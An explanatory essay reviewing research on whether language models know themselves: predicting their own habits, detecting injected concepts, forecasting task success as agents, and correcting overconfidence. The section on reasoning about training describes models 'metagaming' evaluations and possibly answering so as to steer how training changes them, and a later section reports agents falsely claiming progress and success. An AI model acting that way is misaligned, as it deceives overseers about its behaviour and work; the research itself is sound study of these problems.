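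Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' type of training. Llama's accuracy in predicting single replies rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its habits only went from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a model already computes a single reply internally when it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that reply. A habit is spread over thousands of situations, and the model doesn't compute it anywhere. If this is right, training can only teach the model a list of facts about itself, which won't cover a new situation.

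People may face the same difficulty. Dan can say accurately whether he would like to go to the gym right now, but he has to look at his record to know how often he goes.

### When stated preferences match behaviour

Models do better when asked about their preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the same models which of two recipients to give money to. The rankings from the two tasks had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

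Other behaviour followed preferences less closely. The researchers told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked that recipient highly, one tended to be slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. On longer tasks that required the models to act as agents, preferences made no detectable difference.

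The strong result for advice is less surprising than it may seem, because "Which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The second also acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have led the models to use their own rankings. Models are generally consistent across questions of one kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that rankings fitted to some of the choices made by seven models correctly predicted about 94 per cent of their other choices. Blandfort and Pawar would also want to know whether one model's preferences predict another's advice, which Slama and colleagues didn't test. If all five models favour the same recipients, each model's preferences could predict the others' advice too.

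The two studies don't conflict much. What a model says about its own behavior predicts fairly well what it will say when a similar question comes up, but predicts poorly how it will act under pressure or over a long task.

### Noticing an internal state

Ruth knows that she is nervous before her interview, even if she can't predict whether she will finish it. A language model might likewise detect something about its current internal state without being able to predict how it will behave.

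Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a concept to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations while the model processed a text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for an ordinary text to get a pattern that represents capitals. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

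When researchers injected the capitals pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything that could have given the concept away. When the injection was at the right strength and in the right part of the model, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

Lindsey counted a report as introspective awareness only if it was accurate, depended on the state it described, and came from inside the model rather than from reading its own output. Injection tests the second condition well, because the experimenter changes the state and sees whether the report changes too. Lindsey's fourth condition is that the model must represent the fact that it has the thought, not just express the thought. A model injected with "love" might say "I am thinking about love"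 only because the injection made "love" a likely next word. Asking whether it notices anything unusual makes this less likely, but Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that the fourth condition holds.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more directly relevant to self-models. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have checked what it had been about to write, and this check could go wrong, as B.E.'s memory did when it produced recollections of stocktakes that had never happened.

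*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, describes a two-stage mechanism behind such detection in open models. Components that the researchers call gates push the model by default to answer that it notices nothing. Other components respond to many kinds of unusual disturbance and, when active, suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

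The ability to detect injections appeared only after a particular kind of training. Before Google's Gemma 3 27B had learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42 per cent of trials without one and about 40 per cent of trials with one, so it could not tell the two apart. In a family of models with a public training history, false alarms almost vanished after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training to imitate good answers.

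Training to refuse requests seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7 per cent. A model's report that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that it did not detect the change internally.

Researchers dispute how much such detection proves. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had a model read nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a very simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance, at 11 per cent. By the end of that training, the model was right 90 per cent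 of the time. The classifier beat chance even in an untrained network with random settings.

A disturbance of this kind leaves an obvious trace, so a model can learn to report it without being able to inspect the rest of its processing. Rubin and colleagues cite two other reasons for caution. Singh and colleagues showed that models can pass some introspection tests by using clues in the prompt or by detecting only that something is abnormal. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. Similarly, a person who feels unwell but can't tell a headache from hunger has some access to their own state, but not enough to explain it.

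None of these objections shows that the reports are fake. In Lindsey's best cases the model did name the concept, and Macar and colleagues found that no single "say yes" pattern explains detection. But noticing a planted concept one time in five takes much less self-knowledge than a model would need to know why it gave an answer, and it would need even more to know what it will do next month.

### Reasoning about training

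A model's forecasts become harder to interpret if it also considers why someone is asking. OpenAI reports that some of its models engaged in "metagaming", which means that their written reasoning considered what test or training they might be in and what it would reward. In some scenarios, this reasoning had become so elaborate by the end of one stage of training that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model could also misjudge what was rewarded even when it recognized the situation. For example, it might correctly conclude that it was in a safety test but assume that the test rewarded following every instruction, when it was supposed to refuse the dangerous ones.

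A model that reasons like this could also reason about how its answer will affect the version of it that training produces. Ainslie's dieter can think about a piece of chocolate in a similar way, but her choice affects later ones by changing what she expects of herself. A model's answer in training affects its later behaviour more directly, because training adjusts the model according to the answer, whatever the model predicts about itself.

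When such a model says that it would refuse a request, it might be predicting its behavior, trying to keep training from changing that behavior, or giving the answer it expects to be rewarded. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the same question in settings that the model takes to be training and in others that it doesn't, then compare both answers with what it does when it seems to think nobody is testing it.

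## How language models judge which tasks to take on

Some language models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running commands, searching the web or editing files. An agent that misjudges its own abilities can do much more harm than a model that does so when answering one question. If it starts a task it can't do, it may waste hours of computing time, leave a program half rewritten, and report success to someone who then relies on the work. A good forecast at the start would let it decline, ask for help or pass the task to a stronger model. Like Ruth, it should start only if p, its chance of finishing, is above some threshold.

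Such forecasts would also help someone using an agent to do harm. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gives the example of a cyberattack, in which a failed action can alert the target. An agent that could predict which actions would fail would be more dangerous.

### A small example

Suppose two models each face ten tasks and can do five. Each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, so a model should accept a task only if its chance of succeeding is above 50 per cent.

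| | Forecast for the tasks it can do | Forecast for the tasks it can't do | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 35 points |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Model A accepts all ten tasks and earns nothing. Model B gives every task the same forecast, so it has no basis for choosing among them and also earns nothing on average. But A is overconfident with perfect discrimination, which makes its error much easier to correct. If A's owner subtracts 35 points from every forecast, they become 55 and 45 per cent, and A accepts exactly the five tasks it can do and earns $5. No correction of this kind would help B, which isn't overconfident but has no discrimination.

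Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, which is how often a task the model completes gets a higher forecast than one it fails, counting ties as half. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.5, the score random forecasts would get.

### Nine coding contracts

Barkan and colleagues first tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt, and separately had it try. They turned off step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast.

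Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two apart. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, though several of their models still told the two apart better than most Claude models did.

In the next experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in turn. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it gained $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. It could see all its earlier decisions and results. The researchers ran 512 such sequences and chose the contracts so that a model could do half of them on average. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model with perfect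 foresight would average 50 cents a contract, or $4.50 over nine.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over successive contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half of what it was offered, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

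The successful models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Sonnet 3.5 got no better at telling which contracts it could complete, and the others improved only slightly. They could still earn more because they already had some of this ability but hadn't been using it to choose contracts. Suppose a model breaks even by accepting every contract. If it instead accepts only the half it is most confident about, and completes 70 per cent of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, or 20 cents for each contract offered.

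All the models stayed overconfident. Even on the ninth contract, they predicted on average that they would succeed more than half the time.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models had used their forecasts poorly. Each model nearly always accepted a contract when its forecast was above a certain threshold and declined it otherwise, as a rational agent would. These thresholds implied that the models were averse to risk. For example, a model that is indifferent between accepting and declining when it forecasts a 75 per cent chance of success behaves as if losing a dollar were three times as bad as gaining one is good, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the forecasts, and the models earned too little because the forecasts were too high.

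The high thresholds could have other causes. The instructions told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so the models may have been following instructions. Or a model may have learned that it succeeds only half the time when it gives itself an 80 per cent chance of success, and allowed for this when it decided. In that case, its decisions would reflect more self-knowledge than its stated forecasts do.

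The experiment can't show whether the models had privileged access to their own abilities. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from tasks that all the models could do and tasks that none of them could. A model could therefore have chosen perfectly using only general information about which tasks are hard for language models.

### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent gets better at forecasting its own success as it works on a task and learns more about it. They used 499 software repairs and allowed the agent up to 70 commands or other tool calls for each. After each call, they asked the agent how likely it was to succeed. The ten models they tested included GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5.

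All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because they quickly grew confident on tasks they would complete. Later they also grew confident on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than those that didn't. People who underestimate how long their work will take tend to do so before they start, whereas these models made a similar mistake while working.

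In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied three newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. They had one copy of a model do the task and other copies estimate its chance of success. One estimating copy saw only the task and the existing code, another reviewed the finished work, and a third was told to look for bugs in the finished work before giving an estimate.

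| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Ordinary reviewers were slightly worse at telling successes from failures than the copies that hadn't seen the work, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 compared with 0.53 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks this could be chance, but it happened with all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. Before the work, one copy gave a 45 per cent chance of success because the task depended on a setting that was hard to look up. A reviewer that saw the code, which was tidy but failed, gave 82 per cent.

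Copies that followed the work in progress usually lost confidence. For Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was almost useless as a warning. By contrast, Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models grew more confident, but the two studies used different models, tasks and questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy to check an unfinished record for signs of confusion.

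### Early warnings in long tasks

A forecast made partway through a task should give the chance that the whole task will succeed, not the chance that the latest step was right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that a long task often has many possible solutions, so there may be no single correct step at a given point.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early such forecasts become useful. They gave web-research questions to five open models (Qwen3.5 27B and 122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6), which stated their confidence at every step. Their final confidence distinguished right from wrong answers well, with an average score of 0.85. The score was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 nine tenths of the way through. At the halfway point, average confidence was 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of attempts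 went on to succeed.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor early forecasts to agents changing direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil, and found the man only when it combined the clues. Its early confidence applied to searches it later abandoned. On the benchmark this question came from, 87 per cent of attempts included at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 changes.

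If this explanation is right, early forecasts should be better when it is harder to change direction. Changing direction is harder in programming because commands alter files and later steps start from the altered files. GLM-4.7's discrimination partway through a task was 0.66 to 0.72 on command-line tasks and 0.56 to 0.62 on research questions, and agents also changed direction less often on the command-line tasks. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

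### Agents in a simulated home

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), which includes the newest models in these studies, tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6 Pro on 100 tasks in simulated rooms, such as finding some bread, eating it and lying down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. The agent got no error message and had to notice the problem from what it saw.

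Before starting, the eight models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, and all of them judged the outcome more accurately afterwards than beforehand, though they still overestimated what they had achieved. Their estimates of current progress became less accurate as they worked. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that this decline occurs because an agent is usually right to report at the start that it has done nothing, but later has to check each part separately.

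In one attempt, the simulator made the agent drop its bread, which lay in view on the floor. The agent detected that its hand was empty, reported with 88 per cent confidence that it had made progress, and suggested that it had eaten the bread. Mistakes like this also distorted the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, its estimate of how much it would complete in the end rose by 31 points on average, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27 points.

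The models' confidence separated correct initial forecasts from incorrect ones fairly well, with scores from 0.72 to 0.87. Some of this may only reflect how much the tasks varied in difficulty, from a single gesture to a chain of household jobs. A company's higher-tier model was not always better at assessing itself. Terra judged its progress and final results more accurately than Sol did, and Haiku did so more accurately than Sonnet.

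### Guessing at facts

Researchers have also measured a related habit in the latest models, guessing when they don't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the firm Artificial Analysis. One of its measures takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

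Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Yet Astra answered a larger share of the questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That month, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version can't be compared directly with older ones.

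A high rate of guessing doesn't always mean many wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the other 40, giving about 24 wrong answers. A model that answers only 20 correctly and guesses on half of the other 80 gives 40 wrong answers, although its rate is lower.

The guessing rate measures a model's behavior rather than its predictions about itself. It resembles the share of contracts a model accepts among those it would fail. A model might expect its answer to be wrong and give it anyway, because its training rewarded guessing. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero without knowing anything about itself. The tasks also differ, because a model either can or can't recall a fact when the question arrives, whereas success on a long task depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. A low guessing rate is therefore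 little evidence that a model would turn down programming work it couldn't do.

### What reduces the errors

In the contract experiment, showing models their past results helped some but not others. This approach also requires someone to tell the model promptly whether it succeeded, which may be difficult when a fault in a program takes weeks to appear.

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success, but the estimates were still well above the actual success rate. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 a task. In the best cases, it revealed a real problem. For example, one change that failed was a single line meant to make a library website return an extra piece of information. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of success, but a reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 per cent after noticing that another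 part of the program would still leave the information out.

To see whether this was typical, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the bug-finding instruction lowered the estimates for work that passed and work that failed. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the drops were similar, at 11 points for work that passed and 12 for work that failed. This reduced overconfidence but didn't make the estimates better at separating good work from bad. The drops were 5 and 18 points with Gemini 3 Pro, and 8 and 16 with Opus 4.5. The larger drops for failed work suggest that these reviewers found real faults, but the differences could be due to chance.

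A cheaper way to reduce overconfidence is to correct the numbers afterwards. Yang and colleagues replaced each stated confidence q with

σ(a × logit(q) + b)

where logit(q) is the logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q), and σ turns the result back into a probability. They chose a and b for each model and type of judgment by comparing its confidence with its record on other tasks. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for instance, a stated 90 per cent becomes 52 per cent, and 99 per cent becomes 79 per cent. This brought confidence closer to actual accuracy for all eight models. A similar correction worked much better for GPT-5.2-Codex than asking it to find bugs. It cut the average gap between estimates and results to 1 point, compared with 30 for bug-finding.

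But this kind of correction never makes a model better at telling tasks apart, because it doesn't change how the model ranks them by confidence. In Yang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.8 Flash could barely tell its correct judgments about the effect of its latest action from its incorrect ones. After correction, it had nearly the same confidence in all of them. That confidence matched its average accuracy almost perfectly but was useless for deciding which judgments to check. Ruth would have the same problem if she knew only the completion rate for all nurses.

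A correction can also fit less well when the tasks change. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared what models predicted before taking any action with how they did on two sets of command-line tasks. Overconfidence rose from 13 points on the easier set to 15 on the harder one for GLM-5.2, and for two small models, from 22 to 24 for Tmax-9B and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but not by enough. Subtracting the error measured on the easier tasks would have removed most of the overconfidence on the harder ones, though this correction might work less well for tasks that differ more.

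Li and colleagues found that, for research questions, letting an agent finish before deciding whether to try again worked better than interrupting it. They compared two existing methods on two models. One made the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped below 80 per cent. The other waited for the final answer and, if confidence was below 90 per cent, restarted the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps. This fits with low confidence being a better sign of failure at the end of an attempt than halfway through. At the end, 88 per cent of the attempts with confidence below 90 per cent had failed. Halfway through, the figure was 64 per cent, barely above the overall failure rate of 62 per cent. Restarting is reasonable for a web search, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

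It may also be possible to get better forecasts without asking the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes methods that estimate success from an agent's internal activity. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of these methods distinguished successes from failures better than estimates based on the probabilities the model gave to its own output. Agents therefore seem to contain information about their chances of success that is missing from those probabilities, but they may not be able to use it themselves.
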